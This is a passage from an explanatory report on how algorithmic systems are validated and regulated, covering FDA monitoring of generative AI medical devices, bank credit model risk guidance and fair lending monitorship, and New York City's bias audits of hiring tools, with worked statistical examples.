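The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should sometimes "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. Companies would repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, and the company must pay for it before earning anything, which can bankrupt a small firm. Monitoring covers the current version and the people who use it, so it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Delay also harms patients if the device would have helped them in the meantime.

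The main objection is that early patients bear the risk. Suppose the invented insulin app recommends a dangerous dose once in every 400 recommendations, and the company checks 600 recommendations before sale. The company has a 22% chance of finding no dangerous doses. If the app then launches with 20,000 patients who each get one recommendation a week, about 50 a week are recommended a dangerous dose. Clinicians who review 500 random recommendations a week have a 71% chance of seeing at least one dangerous dose in the first week. Monitoring would probably find the fault quickly, but dozens of patients would already have received bad advice. Checking 3,000 recommendations on stored records before sale would almost certainly have found it without exposing any patients.

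A gradual launch would reduce the danger. If the launch began with 500 patients, clinicians could check every recommendation before the patient saw it, and only one or two recommendations a week would be dangerous. The exchange seems reasonable for functions like the rash advice, where mistakes are mild and patients soon notice them. It is much harder to defend for insulin, and harder still for an autonomous stroke order.

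The law is another obstacle. The FDA can keep an unproven device off the market, but no general rule makes companies keep measuring accuracy after sale. The agency might therefore give up its power to block unproven devices in exchange for monitoring it has no general power to require. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. She adds that earlier FDA guidance already allowed companies to fill some gaps with data collected after sale, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

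A pilot programme called TEMPO already goes further by letting companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The Chamber, which represents industry, supports the two axes but wants tests tied to specific tasks, requirements that rise gradually with risk, and standards written with companies. It also asks the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be sufficient evidence.

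Groups representing healthcare providers want developers to answer for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is fair for faults in the model, which a clinic usually can't inspect. But a developer can't easily see whether nurses ignore the warnings or a clinic uses the app for the wrong patients, so hospitals would still have to report what happens.

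When the FDA earlier sought views on monitoring AI, patients pressed for stronger reporting after products are sold, while device companies opposed universal requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight would reach many more people than the FDA's proposal and would probably require a broader definition of a medical device.

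Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is also looking for a new approach. Since 2024 it has run a scheme called AI Airlock, in which companies and officials work out together how to test difficult AI devices. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, US and UK officials discussed their efforts to develop rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

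## Credit models: validation by banks and searches for fairer versions

US bank regulators have published advice on validating models since 2000. A typical credit model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay as agreed, within a period such as two years. The bank approves applicants whose estimated risk is low enough and often charges the riskier ones more. Banks have a strong motive to check these models because bad loans cost them money. They have less reason to look for applicants who were rejected but would have repaid, because each one loses the bank only a little profit and the error doesn't appear in its records.

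### How a bank checks a scoring model

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, gave banks the standard method for validating models, whose three elements are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design suits the intended use. They ask where the data came from, why the developers chose each input and what they assumed. If a bank wants to score car loans with a model built on credit card customers, reviewers should ask for evidence that the same inputs predict default on both kinds of debt. Machine learning models often have no theory to review, so reviewers may instead measure how each input affects the score, or compare the results with those of a simpler model.

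Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what borrowers did. In back-testing, the most common form, the bank uses loans from a period that played no part in building the model. An invented example with 10,000 loans might look like this:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 105 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 165 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 280 |
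| All | 10,000 | 450 | 550 |

Defaults exceed the prediction by 22% overall, but nearly all of the excess is in the riskiest band. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move that band's count by more than about 27, so the model would almost certainly be understating risk there. The small excesses in the other two bands could easily be chance. In practice, a recession can make many borrowers default at once, so a bank has to work out whether the model is wrong or the economy has worsened, and this may take several years of results.

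During monitoring, the bank repeats these checks while the model is in use. While it waits for complete results, it also watches for early signs such as missed payments and compares new applicants with earlier ones using the population stability index, described in the section on medical AI after deployment. SR 11-7 warned that validation matters in good times too, when loss estimates can become too optimistic.

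A bank also needs people who can stop a bad model. Regulators call this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. A validator who reports to the head of lending, and whose bonus depends on the number of loans, would probably have a stake in the approval.

### The guidance of 2011 and its replacement

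On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the three elements and effective challenge but reduces the surrounding expectations.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
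|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, according to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods, including some based on expert judgement | "Complex" quantitative methods; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
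| Validators | Generally staff with no role in developing or using the model | Rigour matters more than where they sit in the organisation |
| Risk in question | "Adverse consequences", including financial loss | "Adverse financial consequences" |

SR 26-2 also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote says regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank never back-tested its credit model can't object to that alone, but could object if the bank was taking dangerous losses as a result.

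The change is defensible because reviewing every minor model annually takes experts away from the important ones, and a small bank with one simple scorecard does not need a national lender's procedures. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they need not validate models every year. But the effect of a rejection on the applicant depends little on the bank's size. A bank with $20 billion in assets that uses a faulty model can turn down thousands of people. The new definition of model risk also excludes their losses unless the bank loses too, through a lawsuit or lost business.

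SR 26-2 covers conventional machine learning scores but excludes the newest technology, generative and agentic AI. A language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and writes a recommendation is therefore outside its scope, although it tells banks to choose suitable controls for such a model themselves.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, The Financial Express described it as still planned, while regulators questioned banks in private about what they were doing. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July 9 note from the consultancy CRA, also called it planned. The request does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

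The OCC has since filled part of the gap on its own. In November it issued *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners named after the administration's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits. Examiners are to consider how much harm a failure could do and how far the system acts alone, and to give less weight to how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible, though it fits awkwardly with SR 26-2, which excludes fixed rules altogether. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the framework sets no expectations that banks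 must meet.

### The applicants a bank never observes

Outcomes analysis has the selective labels problem described in the first section, because a bank has outcomes only for the people it lent to. The effect is easy to calculate in credit.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank approves 600, and 5% of them, or 30 people, default. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all 1,000 would be 3%. If all 400 would have defaulted, it would be 43%. In general, if the bank approves a share *a* of applicants and a share *d* of those default, the rate for everyone lies between

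*a* × *d* and *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*).

The width of that range, here 40 percentage points, equals the share of applicants the bank rejected. Narrowing it requires an assumption or some evidence about the rejected applicants, and having ten times as many applicants would not help.

Neither extreme is plausible. If the old model was any use, rejected applicants would have defaulted more often than approved ones, so the true rate is probably above 5%. The missing data on rejected applicants also causes trouble when a bank wants to replace its model. Suppose a new model would also approve 600 people, but would reject 80 whom the old model approved and accept 80 whom it rejected. The bank knows that 10 of the 80 borrowers the new model would reject defaulted. The new model will therefore have fewer defaults if fewer than 10 of the 80 newly accepted applicants default, but the bank has no repayment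 data on any of them. A test on past borrowers covers only the people both models would approve and those the new model would turn away.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method fits a model to approved applicants and applies it to the rest. Another gives some approved applicants extra weight: if people with a certain record had a 25% chance of approval, each one who got a loan stands in for four applicants. Both methods assume that

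P(default | X, approved) = P(default | X, rejected),

where X is the recorded information. In other words, two applicants with identical records must be equally risky even though the bank approved one and rejected the other.

This assumption often fails where loan officers have discretion. An officer may reject someone because their payslip looks forged but never record that in the data. A fully automated lender avoids this problem because its decisions depend only on recorded inputs. But if its software rejects everyone with a score below 600, there are no approved applicants below 600 to learn from, and the model has to extrapolate from higher scores without anyone having checked that the same pattern holds.

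Many lenders therefore adjust the estimate by judgement. In the example, the choice of adjustment matters a great deal:

| Assumption about the 400 rejected applicants | Defaults among them | Default rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as approved applicants (5%) | 20 | 5.0% |
| Rate predicted by the model (say 12%) | 48 | 7.8% |
| Twice the predicted rate (24%) | 96 | 12.6% |

The bank's own records fit all three rows equally well. Reject inference can usefully make an assumption explicit, but it adds no evidence.

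Credit bureaus can supply actual repayment outcomes for some rejected applicants, because many borrow elsewhere and the bank can look up whether they repaid. However, the other loan may have been smaller or more expensive, and applicants who found another lender were probably safer than those who did not.

The most direct solution is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject. Suppose the bank lends to 40 of the 400 and eight of them default. The estimated default rate for the rejected group is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 35%. The rate for all 1,000 applicants is then about 11%, and plausibly between 7% and 17%, which narrows the range from 40 percentage points to about 10. If each default loses the bank $3,000 and each repaid loan earns it $500, the experiment costs $8,000.

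The method has assumptions too. The lender must choose the 40 at random, without staff removing applicants who worry them, and must lend on the usual terms. The result may not hold in a worse economy. There is also an ethical problem, because a default harms the borrower as well as the bank. A lender can limit the harm by offering small loans and choosing only among applicants just below the cut-off. It will then learn very little about applicants far below the cut-off, but this is probably acceptable because a new model would be most likely to accept those near it.

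### Why thin credit files make scores less reliable

Even a lender that observed every outcome would predict some people's behaviour better than others', because credit bureaus hold more data on some people. A person whose only credit is a card opened last year has what lenders call a thin file, which contains much less information than the file of someone with a mortgage, two credit cards and fifteen years of payments.

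Suppose a lender approves anyone whose risk of default is 8% or less, and 100 people with little credit history apply. Fifty have a 2% risk and 50 have an 18% risk. With enough information, the lender would approve only the first 50. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, its best estimate for everyone is the average, 10%, and the lender rejects all 100. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of these people would default, but the lender rejects the 50 low-risk applicants because the score is imprecise. Imprecision can also get high-risk applicants approved. If the lender accepted risks of up to 12%, it would approve all 100.

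Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measured this effect in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021). They used the credit reports of about 50 million anonymised US consumers, linked to mortgage and demographic data, to test how well widely used scores predicted default in different groups. The scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for people in the bottom fifth of incomes. The main cause was the limited information in the credit reports. Most of the gap would have remained even if the model had been fitted to the data differently, for example by taking group membership into account.

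Blattner and Nelson then simulated the mortgage market and estimated that equally precise scores would reduce the disparity in approval rates by about half. This estimate is less certain than the differences in accuracy, because it depends on how the simulated lenders respond to better information. If the data are the problem, adjusting the model can achieve only limited gains in fairness, and the lender needs to learn more about people with thin files.

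Later evidence suggests that this can work. *Invisible Primes* (2022), by Marco Di Maggio, Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara and Don Carmichael, compared a large online lender's decisions with those a traditional model would have made. The borrowers who gained most from the lender's use of additional data had low credit scores and short credit histories but rarely defaulted. The paper relies on one company's records, and additional data can introduce new disparities. The longest public examination of that risk concerns Upstart.

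### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart runs an online platform that banks use to assess and price consumer loans. Its machine learning model combines credit records with less common information, including the borrower's education. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the company a no-action letter, an assurance that under stated conditions it would not take action over the product. In return, Upstart reported how its model compared with a hypothetical traditional one. According to the Chicago Fed, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. The CFPB added that the model approved borrowers with middling credit scores about twice as often, and that the comparison showed no disparities by race, sex or age that needed further analysis. A later CFPB letter required Upstart to keep testing for disparities and to research less discriminatory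 versions of the model.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more for loans through Upstart than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor. By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and was grouping them by graduates' incomes. It adjusted these groupings so that colleges where one racial group made up at least 80% of students had the same average as the rest.

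Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) explains how the monitor looked for disparities. It divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants, and investigated further if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. For interest rates, it divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, and set the limit at 0.30. The monitor deliberately did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness, because a legitimate criterion might still have a fairer substitute.

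Black applicants' approval ratio was below the 0.90 limit in early 2021 and again in early 2022. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but the ratio stayed above the limit. Hispanic applicants had a higher approval rate than the comparison group in the first period and a lower one in the second, again within the limit. In a joint announcement with the two advocacy groups, Upstart (2024) reported no disparities in pricing. The monitor had found some for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were too small to meet its threshold.

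These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a new model can approve more Black applicants than a traditional model and still approve them at a lower rate than white applicants. Suppose a traditional model approves 20% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants, and a new one approves 40% and 55%. The new model doubles approvals for Black applicants, but their approval rate is still only 0.73 times that of white applicants. Upstart compared its model with a traditional one in a letter to the FDIC, which says that in 2023, by the company's own research, its model approved 116% more Black applicants than a traditional model would have and charged rates 34% lower. The monitor compared approval rates between groups under Upstart's model. National Mortgage News quotes Upstart's head of regulatory affairs calling the model "one of the most fair and inclusive in the market",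 and the company described the remaining disparity as an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity. Both points may well be true. The monitor wrote that such disparities are common in credit models and do not by themselves show a breach of the law.

The monitor also tested whether any input served as a stand-in for race or sex, and found no evidence that one did. Some inputs could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but this did not seem to be why they helped predict default. The test examined inputs one at a time, so it could have missed a stand-in that the model formed internally by combining several inputs.

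### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the legal test that the monitor applied, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group must show that the model meets a legitimate business need. The model may still be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need. There are usually many ways to build a credit model with nearly the same accuracy, and they do not all reject the same people, so it is worth searching among them. The monitor went about it as follows:

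1. An optimisation program tried many combinations of the existing inputs, looking for ones that reduced the disparity while keeping most of the accuracy.
2. The team retrained the model on the promising combinations and adjusted its settings, such as those that govern how training proceeds.
3. It calculated accuracy and disparities for every version.
4. It ruled out versions that were meaningfully less accurate, failed ordinary validation, or created or worsened a disparity for another group. A version that predicted risk much less accurately for one group would also have failed.
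5. It redrew the sample many times to check that the reduction in disparity was larger than chance would produce.

The search found a version that would probably have been acceptable and would have reduced the disparity for Black applicants. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended applying the method to later versions.

Selective labels limited the whole exercise because the training data, as Relman Colfax acknowledges, contained only loans that Upstart had approved and borrowers had accepted. If the old model had wrongly rejected a certain kind of applicant, the current model and every alternative would have repeated the error, and no accuracy figure would have revealed it. Approving a small number of applicants at random could have exposed it.

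### How equal must the accuracy be?

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations. For example, Upstart accepted the 0.90 threshold, although it cited costs as a reason to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. But the two sides never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model may lose.

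The monitor estimated the range within which the current model's performance was likely to fall and accepted any alternative inside that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. Suppose the current model has an accuracy of 0.750, with a likely range of 0.742 to 0.758. The monitor would accept a fairer model that scores 0.745. But both models are scored on the same borrowers, so an unusually hard-to-predict sample lowers both scores about equally, and the difference between them can be measured much more precisely than either score. If that difference were 0.005, with a likely range of 0.003 to 0.007, Upstart would conclude that the fairer model is less accurate.

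On the narrow statistical question, Upstart has the better method, because a direct comparison is the right way to test whether two models differ. The company also argued that its business depends on accuracy, because its funding comes from banks and investors who care about small errors in predicted default and early repayment and might leave over a loss of accuracy that an ordinary bank could absorb.

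The monitor instead asked whether the difference would matter in practice, since even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough borrowers. The current model also has an advantage because its developers tuned it to the same measure used to judge the alternatives. If an alternative has to match it exactly, lenders will hardly ever adopt one. The monitor noted that some lenders accept a fall of up to 5% in a standard accuracy measure before they would rebuild a model. Such lenders would find it hard to argue that a smaller fall is unacceptable when the purpose is fairness. In the monitor's own tests, the alternative was practically indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting default alone. The estimated business effects included direct gains for Upstart but possible costs to its lenders and investors.

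The monitor seems right to ask how much loss a lender should tolerate, but its answer is less convincing. To the extent that its range reflects the size of the sample, the tolerated loss depends on how much data the lender has. With four times as many borrowers, the range in the example would shrink to between 0.746 and 0.754, and the fairer model would fail even though neither the model nor the business had changed. It would be better to decide before the search how large a loss the business can bear, in dollars or extra defaults, and then use Upstart's direct comparison to check whether the alternative stays within that limit. The MASAI breast screening trial also set its limit in advance.

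Neither side could cite a court decision that settled the matter. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Some courts have required the alternative to be "equally effective", while others have required only that it serve the lender's needs. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

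### What lenders owe applicants

The duty to explain a rejection is much clearer. Under ECOA and Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must also name the bureau that supplied the report and disclose the credit score it used, with the key factors that lowered the score.

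Complicated models are not exempt from the requirement to give reasons. A lender can estimate the reasons by replacing each of an applicant's inputs in turn with a typical approved applicant's value and seeing which changes raise the score most. If lower card balances would add 30 points and a longer credit history 20, those are the main reasons. The results depend somewhat on who counts as typical, and when inputs are correlated, the method can split their effect between them or hide it. An accurate explanation doesn't show that the decision was sound, but it lets an applicant spot a wrong balance, which no validation exercise would catch.

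Liability for disparate impact is much less settled. ECOA covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other housing loans. Both ban intentional discrimination, including the use of a close stand-in for race. For decades, federal agencies also read both laws as banning practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and the Upstart monitor relied on that reading.

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed rewriting Regulation B so that ECOA would not cover it. Lenders should check which text was in force on the date of a decision, since the commentary that the monitor quoted belongs to the older version. As part of the April 2026 overhaul of model guidance, the OCC also rescinded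 its 1997 advice on credit scoring, which had warned lenders about keeping an input when a comparably predictive one would discriminate less.

Supporters of these changes argue that ECOA's text bans discrimination against applicants but doesn't mention effects, and that fear of liability based on statistics pushes lenders towards adjusting results by race. Opponents reply that a model can do great harm without anyone intending it, as the care management algorithm did, and that Congress knew of the effects test when it amended ECOA. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. It recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and an agency can't overturn that ruling, so private parties can still sue mortgage lenders. ECOA protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official CFPB rule, even if a court later rejects the rule, but this protection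 doesn't cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

States have taken up some of the enforcement. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules covering lending in December 2025. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its model for disparate impact, that its use of the average default rate at an applicant's college put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that it gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up controls over them. A national lender therefore still has good reason to run a search like the one at Upstart, even if no federal examiner asks to see the results.

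## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Upstart's monitor compared approval rates between groups because the company had agreed to it. New York City requires a similar comparison from employers that rely heavily on hiring software and makes them publish the results. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, so researchers have had time to study what employers published.

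### Which tools count, and what employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or AI to give a score, category or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

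Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first needs an audit because it gives the score half the weight and divides the rest between experience and a written test. The second gives all three equal weight, so it does not need an audit.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's results, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer started using the tool.

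At least ten business days before using such a tool, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications it assesses. Applicants can also ask for a different selection process, but the city's rule does not oblige employers to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless calls this a right to opt out.

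The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day a tool is used without an audit is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost about $547,000. Fines for missing notices would add to that.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides the number selected in each group by the number who applied. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. DCWP's rule includes a worked example, from which these three groups come:

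| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The auditor does the same for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women and Asian men.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the formula. In DCWP's second example, a tool rates 168 applicants for "culture fit". Fifty of the 92 men (54.3%) and 34 of the 76 women (44.7%) score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

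This method can miss disparities because few employers interview half of their applicants. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But the 20 highest scorers might be 15 men and five women. An employer that interviews only those 20 selects women at a third of the rate of men, yet the required calculation would still give a ratio of 1.00.

### The four-fifths rule and small groups

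US employers usually judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines quoted in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination, which can also occur at higher ratios.

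Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to the audit results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The four-fifths rule also does not account for the number of applicants. In the table, Black applicants' ratio of 0.84 is above 0.8, but with nearly 1,200 Black and white applicants, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. In the same example, the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.79 compared with white men, the most-selected group. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.68. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 1.40,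 so the tool might be putting these women at a severe disadvantage or favouring them.

DCWP lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. But when the whole sample is small, a group of only a few people can exceed 2%. The "culture fit" example has four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which tied them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, their rate would have been 100%, and every other group's ratio would have dropped by about a quarter. A minimum number of people, or a confidence interval beside each ratio, would work better than a minimum percentage.

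### Is the audit a test of fitness?

The audit compares how often a tool selects applicants from different groups. It does not examine whether the people selected do the job better. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would be useless for finding good workers, but it would do very well in the audit. With enough applicants, every group's ratio would be close to 1.00. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under federal civil rights law, any screening device is assessed on whether it measures what the job requires.

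The audit is incomplete even as a test of discrimination, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject nearly everyone over 50, or most people with a disability, and still have excellent published ratios. Auditors could examine these groups voluntarily, but Gerchick and colleagues found that hardly any did.

Their study is the most complete examination of the audits so far. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these reports, 75% used historical data from real applicants and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the data source for the other 9%.

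Historical data may come mostly from other employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data, however little, or if it has never used the tool before. The pool can also mix different kinds of job. Suppose a vendor pools 10,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and one employer supplied 200 of them. At that employer, the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.50. If the tool selected 50% of men and 46% of women everywhere else, the employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.91.

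Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports from different employers, apparently because the reports drew on the same analysis. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

Test data can be worse. Employers may use it when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP sets no standards for it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and others used data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. Such audits provide no evidence about how the tools treat real applicants.

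Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer them. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had given it. DCWP's first example leaves out 250 such people. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. These bounds assume that the missing people all belong to a single group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8, enough to make a published "pass" doubtful.

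### How many employers published an audit?

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
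|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider can't check this without knowing how much weight the employer gives to the score. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell from the lack of an audit whether an employer complied with the law. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

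Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a large discrimination case can cost more than the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

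This selection makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. But neither finding can show how common low ratios are among all the tools employers use.

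### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. The auditors also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one case of non-compliance.

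The second comparison probably understates the problem. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that DCWP had picked the 32 companies from published research that identified them as having posted audits. Employers that had posted nothing were not in the sample. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits.)

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations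 the auditors had identified.

Applicants who receive no notice will seldom know that software scored their applications, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce complaints. Wright and colleagues believed that DCWP lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative; the Comptroller concluded that it had this power but rarely used it.

The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that DCWP has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). His priorities include algorithmic decisions, subscriptions and hidden fees, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity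 will go to hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how it hires them, but doesn't change the duties of private employers.

### Colorado, California and Connecticut

Under Colorado's AI Act as passed in 2024, employers using AI to make or strongly influence hiring decisions would have had to assess the risk of discrimination every year, notify applicants and explain rejections. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite the law. Employers therefore need to check which version, if any, now applies.

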